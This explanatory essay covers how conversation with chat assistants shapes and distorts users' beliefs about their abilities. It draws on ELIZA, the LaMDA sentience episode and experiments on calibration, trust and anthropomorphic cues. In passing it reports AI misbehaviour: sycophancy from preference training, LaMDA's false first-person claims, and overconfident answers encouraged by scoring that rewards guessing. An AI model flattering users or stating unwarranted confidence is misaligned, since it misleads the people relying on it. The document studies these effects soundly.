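# How conversation with language models shapes, and distorts, beliefs about what they can do

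## What a conversation can show about a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let a person type messages to such a model and read its replies. Most people learn what these systems can do by chatting with them. So do many practitioners, meaning anyone who builds with, deploys, oversees or relies on a language model at work. Chatting with a system is an easy and often informative way to learn about it, but a conversation does not show what produces the replies, how often the same request would fail, or how the system would do on questions nobody asked.

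### From language model to chat assistant

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for each token that might follow. In pretraining, the first phase of building a model, developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about ten times as large for a probability of one in a thousand as for one in two, and training reduces the average penalty. After training, the weights stay fixed. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the outcome is a distribution over possible continuations, and a user sees a sample from it. So two people can ask the same model the same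 question, and one can get a right answer while the other gets a wrong one.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make the model converse, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on the preferences of human raters who compare its answers. Both steps change the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so its friendly first-person manner is not a separate layer that can be removed. This training can also make a model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

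The company builds a product around the trained model. A system prompt, which users normally do not see, gives the model instructions before the user's first message. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web. The model produces text that the surrounding software treats as a command, and the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. Some products also store notes from earlier chats and insert them into later ones, which can make it look as if the model itself has learned.

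All this greatly affects what a model can do but barely changes how the chat window looks. Lin reports that adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 percent on FreshQA, a test of factual questions. On a genomics test, a model connected to the web services of a public biology database scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Filters in the official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics, but independent groups have altered the public weights to produce versions that answer questions on those topics. Two users could therefore chat with "DeepSeek-R1" and give opposite but accurate accounts of it.

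### How people form a picture of the system

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system can do, how it does it and when it fails. Someone who lets an assistant draft a letter of complaint but works out the refund by hand is acting on a mental model, even if they couldn't describe it. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls such beliefs "Theory of Machine", after Theory of Mind, psychologists' term for the capacity to infer what other people think and intend. The two are close in practice because chatting with an assistant encourages people to do what they already do with each other, which is to ask, listen and adjust their expectations.

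Calibration is the match between how likely someone thinks success is and how often it occurs. A shopkeeper who expects a language model to translate nine in ten customer emails correctly is well calibrated if about nine in ten come out right, and overconfident if only six do. Such overconfidence easily leads to overreliance, which means accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants.

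Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as understanding or intention, to something that is not human. A user who takes a chatbot's "I'm doing well" as a report of its mood is anthropomorphizing it. The fluency heuristic is the habit of treating text that reads easily and confidently as more likely to be true or competent. A tenant who believes a crisp, well-organized answer about a rental deposit more readily than a halting one with the same content is using this heuristic. The habit makes some sense with people, since someone who explains a subject smoothly has often studied it. But a language model writes smoothly about nearly everything, whether or not the content is right, so fluency loses most of its value as a sign of accuracy or competence.

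Selective exposure means seeing an unrepresentative sample of a model's behaviour because of the prompts, versions and examples one happens to meet. A traveller who asks an assistant only about restaurants in Paris and Rome may get excellent advice, but won't learn how well it handles a small town in Moldova. People still generalize from such samples, and researchers call the rule they follow the human generalization function.

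### ELIZA and the evidence it left

People drew broad conclusions from short conversations with computers decades before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that replied to typed English. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for research on human-machine conversation, and on the interpretation and misinterpretation it involves, rather than to invent a chatbot.

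ELIZA took its replies from a script, a file of keywords and rules. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* why this role suited a program with almost no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose rather than concluding that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats.

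In the published sample conversation, a user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and the program prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". The script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper shows each step. The program scans the sentence, finds the keyword "I'm" and swaps it for "you're". It discards everything before the keyword, here "He says", and rewrites the rest as "you are depressed much of the time". It then tries a series of patterns, one of which fits any text that contains "you are" followed at some point by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The program copies the word it found to the end of a stock sentence, "I am sorry to hear you are", prints the result, and moves a counter to the next stock sentence on the list.

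The user's next line, "It's true. I am unhappy", fits the same pattern, so the program prints sentence number two, a question about whether coming here will help the user not to be unhappy. It reads like a considerate follow-up. When a line contained no keyword, the program either printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back an earlier statement that had contained the word "my". Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that, apart from this last device, each reply in the sample depended only on the line just before it, and the reader supplied any continuity. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that popular accounts underrate the design of ELIZA, which was a platform for many scripts. That is a fair point about the program, but DOCTOR's sympathetic replies were still templates.

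Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A year later, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. She typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum (1966) thought that speakers maintain their sense of being understood by crediting the other party with knowledge and insight, until the replies become too hard to explain away. ELIZA showed that a simple program is enough to start this process. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote, because people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output and had to judge how far to believe it. For him, the crucial test of understanding was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, which the ability to keep a conversation going does not establish.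 DOCTOR's rules concealed every misunderstanding, and he wanted later versions to expose them. One later version, asked for the area of a ball, first printed its assumption that a ball is a sphere and waited for the user to confirm it.

The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is there later became known as the ELIZA effect. The original episode is weak evidence for it. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, compared archived and printed versions of the sample conversation and found that somebody had tidied it before publication. None of the published versions names the user, and the team considered whether she was a composite, although in August 2024 they reported being fairly sure of the secretary's identity. The anecdote also changed over the years. In a recording broadcast by 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum recalls that he called her in and sat her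 down at the keyboard. Her request for privacy doesn't show what she believed about the program, because anyone whose employer is reading over their shoulder has reason to want privacy. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to drop the role, so some of what he observed was people following instructions.

The first well-known controlled evidence that people respond socially to computers came in the 1990s. *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass and colleagues, proposed that people apply social rules to computers without reflection, even while agreeing that computers have no feelings or intentions. In one experiment from 1997, participants rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice, and favoured the male voice on technical subjects.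 In another, people did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them. The voice result matters most for beliefs about ability, because the voice changed how competent the computer seemed but had no bearing on the quality of its teaching. The effect may not be permanent. When researchers repeated some of the early experiments about thirty years later, people no longer treated desktop computers this way. New experiments are therefore needed to establish how people respond to today's chat assistants.

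### What a test adds

A tester decides on the questions, the scoring and the number of trials before seeing any answers. In a conversation, the user picks the next question based on the last reply, judges the answers without a fixed scoring rule, and stops when satisfied or fed up.

The number of trials matters more than most people expect. A system that succeeds only 37 percent of the time would still answer three questions in a row correctly about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05), so three right answers are only weak evidence against a system that fails more often than it succeeds. With 80 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the true rate probably lies between 72 and 88 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the work being judged, which is seldom true when they grew out of one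 another in a chat.

A single correct solution to a hard problem in conversation shows that a language model can produce such a solution at least sometimes, provided the user can check it and the model could not simply have copied the answer. A single bad failure likewise shows that such failures are possible. An open-ended chat can also reveal behaviour that no tester had thought to write a question about. However, conversation is a poor way to estimate how often any of these things happen.

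A test measures only the arrangement that the testers set up, so Lin wants evaluators to report the prompts, sampling settings, tools and workflow along with the score. Two medical trials show how much the workflow can matter. In a 2024 randomized trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone beat the conventional group by 16 points, so its score alone would have been a poor guide to how much it helped the doctors. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the clinician and the AI first made separate assessments, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of both. Clinicians in that trial scored 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources.

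### Three ways to be wrong

People can misjudge how well a language model performs overall, how its performance varies across tasks, or how it works. Suppose an assistant gets 95 percent of summaries and 45 percent of scheduling problems right. A manager who expects 75 and 25 percent knows which task is harder for it and by how much, but underestimates its accuracy on both by 20 percentage points.

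A colleague who expects 70 percent on both tasks makes an error of pattern. If the two tasks come up equally often, the colleague's average is right, so they count as calibrated under the definition given earlier. But they will waste time checking summaries and let bad schedules through. Studies that ask people only how good a system is overall cannot detect this error.

Misconceptions about how a model works are harder to notice, because people can hold them for a long time and still predict its behavior well. Lin cites user studies in which people confuse generating text with searching for it, or misunderstand what a product stores about them. Someone who mistakes a generated reference for a search result has no reason to check that the source exists. After the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* exposed court citations that an AI system had made up, judges began to order lawyers to disclose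 or certify their use of AI. Misconceptions can also lead people to underestimate a model. "It only predicts the next word" correctly describes a step in the process, but people who stop there tend to overlook what the same model can do with tools and repeated attempts.

Each of the three errors can make people underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. By late 2026 the strongest models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Well before that, Lin notes, a system that retrieves and synthesizes scientific papers reached 85.2 percent precision on questions about the research literature, while PhD-level experts with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions reached 73.8 percent. Many people formed their picture of chat assistants from older or weaker versions, and they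 may now ignore sound corrections from a language-learning app or, in an example from In-Mind, refuse an AI-assisted triage system that could get them seen sooner in a crowded emergency room.

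## The same information as a chat and as a page

Anyone who judges a language model by chatting with it reacts to both the content and the form of its answers. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the content fixed and changing the form. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind, both preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis plans were filed in advance.

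### Identical words in different formats

The participants, 1,222 adults in the UK, received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the Titanic. They were randomly assigned to receive the answers as a Wikipedia page, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa reading them aloud. Half of the answers each person received were accurate. The others contained two to four errors, some of which contradicted the surrounding text, so a careful reader could catch them without knowing the subject. The advice in one answer was to make loud noises when meeting a wolf to avoid being noticed. People rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

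The two conversational formats together earned higher ratings than the page. In the first experiment, with 556 people, format accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.11). In the second, with 666 people, it accounted for 3 percent. Format had only a small effect on how well people could tell accurate answers from faulty ones, which matters more for a user (0.03 and 0.02). The evidence against listening is stronger than the evidence against typed chat. Listeners did worse than readers of the page in both experiments, while viewers of the typed chat did clearly worse only in the second (p = 0.029), since the difference in the first could easily be chance (p = 0.212). Between the experiments the researchers dropped two topics, one of which had produced odd ratings in both conversational formats.

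Brand names cannot explain the pattern, because half the people in the second experiment saw versions without branding and it made no difference. When asked in general terms, participants called online encyclopedias the most trustworthy of the three sources, but they then gave the encyclopedia's text the least credit.

Anderl and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether the format changes some impression that in turn goes with higher credibility. The best candidate was social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment it averaged 3.72 out of 7 for the typed chat and 2.49 for the page, and people who felt it more strongly found the information more credible. Ease of reading also went with credibility, but people found the identically worded chat and page equally easy (5.95 and 5.97) and the voice harder (5.61), so the fluency heuristic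 cannot explain an advantage for the chat over the page. The analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers measured these impressions once, at the end, and did not vary them. People also enjoyed the voice assistant least, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The design does not separate the effect of presenting the text as a reply to somebody's question from the effect of making the viewer wait for the words. Nobody in either experiment typed a question, chose a topic or challenged an answer. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real use. That is plausible, but a real user can also ask "Are you sure?", which might weaken it, and the experiments cannot show which influence is stronger. Warmth and personality played no part, because the wording never varied.

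*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a Polish experiment in which 405 people viewed still images of four health texts, without typing anything themselves. The texts were laid out as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Format made no difference to how credible people found the true texts. The false ones, which promoted urine therapy and denied that most people with high blood pressure need drugs, had average credibility ratings of 2.17 out of 5 as an article, 2.56 as a chat and 2.83 as a forum post. The forum result counts against any explanation that depends on AI in particular. However, the forum page also displayed voting buttons and a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the experiment used only four texts, so it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of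 conversation. How often people used language models had no relation to how credible they found the chat texts (r = 0.01).

The best comparison for live exchanges comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed an issue with a model for two to ten turns or read a 200-word message that the same model had written. Conversation moved opinions 41 percent more than the message did with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5, or about 3 and 3.6 extra points on a 100-point scale. But the content also differed, since a model in conversation can answer each person's objections and usually says more.

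A chat also differs from a page in what it lets people check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the supporting evidence, which makes it hard to tell the source from the summary.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Credibility ratings show which format people believe more, but not how much belief a text deserves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked 301 American participants to each read forty answers from a language model and estimate the probability that each was correct. The researchers could then compare these estimates with whether the answers were correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

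The researchers measured the model's confidence as a probability. For multiple-choice questions, the model gives each option from A to D a probability, and they used the probability of the option it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". A chat window displays neither number, so users can judge the model's confidence only from the wording. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and the user's confidence in its answers match the actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones.

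The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error, Σ (n/N) × |c − a|, where n is the number of answers in a bin, N the total, c the bin's average confidence and a its accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 50 with an internal confidence of 90 percent and 50 with an internal confidence of 50 percent. If it gets 45 of the first group and 25 of the second right, its calibration error is zero. A user who reads these answers, all equally polished, and gives each a 90 percent chance of being right has an error of 0.20, because only 70 are right.

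The AUC measures discrimination. It is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of right and wrong answers. The model has higher confidence in the right answer in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and equal confidence in 850, so its AUC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. The user's AUC is 0.5.

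If the user lowered every estimate to 70 percent, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.5, which is the error of pattern described earlier. Someone who could see the model's confidence and had time to check 50 answers would check the 50 least confident ones and catch 25 of the 30 errors, while the user, picking at random, would catch about 15.

The measured AUCs were not far from these, at 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for the GPT-4o model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, most of this error was overconfidence.

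The size of that overconfidence depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the models' confidence levels about evenly, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. A person with a fair idea of how GPT-3.5 usually did on such exams may well have looked overconfident here. That would not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since someone who starts with a high estimate can still rate some answers above others.

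### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation in nine versions. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and the text was long, short or only the statement of certainty. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34 and its bare statements about nine. People's confidence fell when the model wrote that it was unsure. It rose when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

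The model had already chosen its answer when a second prompt asked it to explain that answer, so a wrong choice got a paragraph of reasons just as a right one did. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has given an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer. They also suspect that training on human preferences plays a part, since raters tend to like longer and more detailed explanations. Most participants could not test the reasons, which made it tempting to go by how many there were. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time.

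The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. They simulated this by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit. In this subset both gaps narrowed clearly, although people's calibration error generally stayed above the model's. People's own answers got no better, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply the right one. Matched wording is therefore a promising remedy, but it would mainly help people know when to look something up.

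### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that hardly appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time. Some participants could ask this model for advice, others had no AI, and all could write "I don't know".

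In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. The second study, with 812 people, also measured confidence, and some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

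| Condition | Withheld an answer | Mean confidence (0–100) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money | 1% | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money | 21% | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, money | 2% | 73.5 | 17% |

Without AI or money, people's average confidence was within two points of their accuracy, but with AI it was 66 points too high. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own.

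Money helped a little. In the third study, which reminded people of the payment before every question, participants with AI asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, got 16 percent right instead of 11, and withheld 8 percent of their answers instead of 2. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on withholding, but none of their three tests supported this.

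These experiments compare AI advice with no advice, so they do not show that the chat format caused the harm. The fourth study suggests that seeing a ready answer is enough, even without a chat. Its advice appeared next to the question, as a search engine's summary does, and the share of withheld answers still fell from 35 to 1 percent.

### When trust in fluent text is a mistake

The film questions were designed to trap participants, who had no way of knowing it. The researchers also tried stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which often got five of the six questions right and failed only on the hardest. Under the payment rule, a guess earns money on average whenever it is more likely than not to be right, so participants who trusted one of those models would usually have earned money by doing so. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave varied the AI's accuracy. They found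 that accurate advice reduced the harm from time pressure, while faulty advice made people less accurate even when they had an incentive to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct.

Suppose a model gets 95 percent of one kind of question right and always writes equally smoothly. A person who believes each answer with 95 percent confidence is calibrated, even if the smooth prose persuaded them. They become overconfident when they bring the same confidence to a kind of question the model gets right 60 percent of the time, because the equally smooth prose gives no sign of the difference. Trusting longer answers more is a mistake at any level of accuracy, at least when length is unrelated to correctness, as it was in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues.

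Some evidence suggests that readers are harder to fool than this. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people judge fifteen pieces of chatbot advice on common symptoms. Inaccurate advice scored two points lower on a seven-point trust scale, and whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference. This counts against the claim in the review *Why we believe chatbots* that trust depends on a reply's polish rather than its accuracy. But between 11 and 36 percent of participants still accepted each inaccurate piece as accurate. The study is also exploratory, and no clinician checked which advice was right. Still, the difference from the exam questions makes sense, because most adults know something about heartburn and fever and can judge the advice by more than its style.

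### How well current models signal doubt

Fluent wording would mislead less if models marked their doubtful answers. Models can rate their confidence when asked for a number, but how well that number matches their accuracy varies greatly. A September 2026 audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave its answers an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82 percent of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy, but the model became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material. Across models from six labs, 72 percent of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more.

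*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, but this is modest evidence because only one person was tested, on a small multiple-choice test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was consistently underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

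A model, like a person, can have good discrimination but poor calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least an even chance of settling, and then estimate its chances on each. The estimates were far too high. But the problems it later solved had, more often than not, received the higher estimates, so a mathematician could have used them to decide where to start.

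An ordinary chat reply contains no such number, only words like "probably" and "might". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models use these words unreliably, although careful prompting made them competitive with other methods. Information about how likely an answer is to be correct is often present inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's internal activations to predict how often it would answer a question correctly, even when nobody had asked about confidence. The model's stated confidence followed a different internal signal, almost unrelated to the first.

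Part of the reason is how developers score models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* does penalize wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, the test's measure of wrong guessing. A company that chooses its assistant by accuracy alone may therefore pass over the one that is more likely to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong.

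## Human-like cues and the abilities people infer from them

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had been assigned to check whether it showed prejudice, for example against particular religions. He recalled in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...* (2022) that he continued the conversations "for my own personal edification" until "one day it told me it had a soul". CNN (2022) reported thousands of messages in total. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a neural network, so ignorance of the technology can't explain his conclusion. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise.

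### Lemoine's questions and LaMDA's answers

*Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a memo Lemoine wrote for colleagues with an unnamed collaborator, presents its evidence as an interview. Near the start, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA's answer began with "Absolutely". Nobody had first asked whether it was sentient. Later he asked what they could talk about to "show off your version of sentience", and which other topics would help convince people. He also told LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. A language model continues the text it is given, and the natural continuation of this text was a machine arguing that it was sentient.

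Lemoine did ask whether he might be projecting and how he could tell that the feelings were real, but he put these questions to LaMDA. One answer was that its code contained variables for tracking emotions. Lemoine replied that the code was mostly a huge network in which nobody knew how to find feelings. Other answers were plainly false. LaMDA's list of joys included spending time with friends and family, and in earlier chats it had produced memories of being in a classroom, which its later output described as attempts to empathize. These were good reasons to distrust the rest of its output about its inner life.

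Like ELIZA's sample conversation, the LaMDA interview was tidied, and it reads more smoothly than the original conversations did. Lemoine and his collaborator assembled it from nine chats held on two days, reordered some exchanges and edited some of their own prompts, including the one that introduced sentience. They marked the edited prompts, kept LaMDA's wording and linked to the full transcripts. They also wrote that LaMDA's personality could vary between conversations, which readers could not see in the merged interview.

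Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. Curtis and Savulescu's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* quotes a spokeswoman, who added that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". The company called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded", put him on leave in June and fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies.

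Outside researchers mostly agreed with Google about LaMDA. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the effect to seeing a face in the moon. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu appealed to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the symbols. They argued that LaMDA works the same way, so its claims to be conscious should not be believed. Philosophers still dispute Searle's argument. It would also apply to every program of this kind, whatever its replies, so it can't help anyone judge which conversations reveal something about the program.

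The AI Weirdness post *Interview with a squirrel* bears more directly on the LaMDA transcript. The blogger wrote an introduction saying that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was secretly a squirrel, then interviewed it as a reporter. The replies described running, jumping and eating a lot, and invited doubters to come and see. With different introductions, the same model answered as a tyrannosaurus and as the Chicago River. The demonstration used another company's model and examples the blogger had picked, so it cannot prove that LaMDA felt nothing. But if a model's account of itself changes with whatever premise the user supplies, the account is very weak evidence for that premise.

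The interview was better evidence of what LaMDA could do. In it, LaMDA gave a sensible reading of a Zen koan and made up an animal fable on request, so it could do such things at least sometimes. According to *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the system, the developers had trained it to give interesting replies. Lemoine inferred understanding from this skill with language, then feelings from understanding, and finally concluded that LaMDA was a person whose consent mattered. His call for experiments on LaMDA's possible cognition was more reasonable than that conclusion.

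### Liking, trust and beliefs about ability

Few users reach Lemoine's conclusion, so experiments are a better guide to the ordinary effect of human-like cues. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, list first-person pronouns, phrases like "I understand", names, voices and emojis among these cues. They cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on text-based chatbots, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' "social responses". That category includes attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour, so the average effect could be positive even if no one changed their mind about what the chatbot can do.

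Liking an assistant, trusting it and believing it has a particular ability are different responses, and any of them can change without the others. If a cooking assistant chats pleasantly about somebody's grandmother's recipes, the user may like its company, trust its instructions for preserving beans without looking them up, and believe it can plan a dinner for eight guests with different allergies. Human-like cues don't always increase liking. Ferrario and colleagues also mention studies in which such cues made users angrier, or frustrated those who were experienced.

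In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured several of these outcomes separately. Their 115 participants (average age 21) knew they were talking to an AI. Each was randomly assigned one topic (biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships) to discuss with Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal for 58 participants, and varied two kinds of empathy for the other 57. Everyone went through all nine combinations of levels twice, for 18 interactions per person and 2,070 in all, and rated the chatbot after every second interaction.

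The table gives the average change in the ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the minimal level.

| Rating | Warmth, medium | Warmth, maximal | Competence, medium | Competence, maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | +1.31 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Closeness | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.51 | +0.41 |
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +0.53 | +2.56 | +3.02 |
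| Perceived competence | +0.44 | +0.40 | +2.47 | +2.97 |

Warmth mostly made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mostly made it seem more trustworthy and useful. Of the ratings in the table, perceived competence is the closest to a belief about ability. A warmer chatbot seemed more competent, but only by less than half a point, about a sixth of the gain from instructing it to be competent. Competence had a larger effect on perceived warmth, with medium competence raising the chatbot's warmth rating by 1.1 points.

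Most of the effects came from the step from minimal to medium warmth or competence. People noticed the further increase in warmth, rating the maximally warm chatbot more than a point warmer than the medium one, but they hardly found it more human and trusted it no more. The further increase in competence was less noticeable, since the medium and maximal versions seemed only half a point apart. Making a curt assistant civil should therefore change users' impressions more than making a civil assistant effusive.

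In the empathy results, instructions to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human (by 0.46 points at the medium level) but no more trustworthy or competent. Instructions to take the user's perspective raised trust by 0.53 and perceived competence by 0.74. But they barely changed how well people thought the chatbot took their perspective, so the gains may have come from better answers. The warmth results are uncertain for a similar reason. Gemini wrote every reply afresh, and a minimally warm reply may also have been less helpful. Nobody graded the replies, so the experiment cannot show whether the small gain in perceived competence was a mistake.

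Kadambi and colleagues suggest that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their test found no significant interaction between friendliness and competence (p = 0.154). The topic of conversation had a clearer effect on how human the chatbot seemed. In the warmth experiment, participants rated its human-likeness 4.09 on average for personal topics and 3.32 for factual ones, but their ratings of trust and competence didn't differ reliably by topic.

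### Machine, tool or companion

People also pick up ideas about chatbots before they type anything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 American adults without specialist knowledge into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible social companions. The fourth group saw no video. All participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired.

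The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering things, to 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Emotional capacities averaged 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for bodily capacities, such as tiredness, stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so people were doing more than repeating what they had just heard.

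People who had seen the companion video credited the models with the most developed minds, but trusted their output less than people who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Measuring only trust would have missed the companion video's main effect, which was on beliefs about the models' minds. The machine and tool videos barely changed beliefs about the models' mental capacities, but made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Only the machine video left people feeling more positive about language models than those who had watched nothing.

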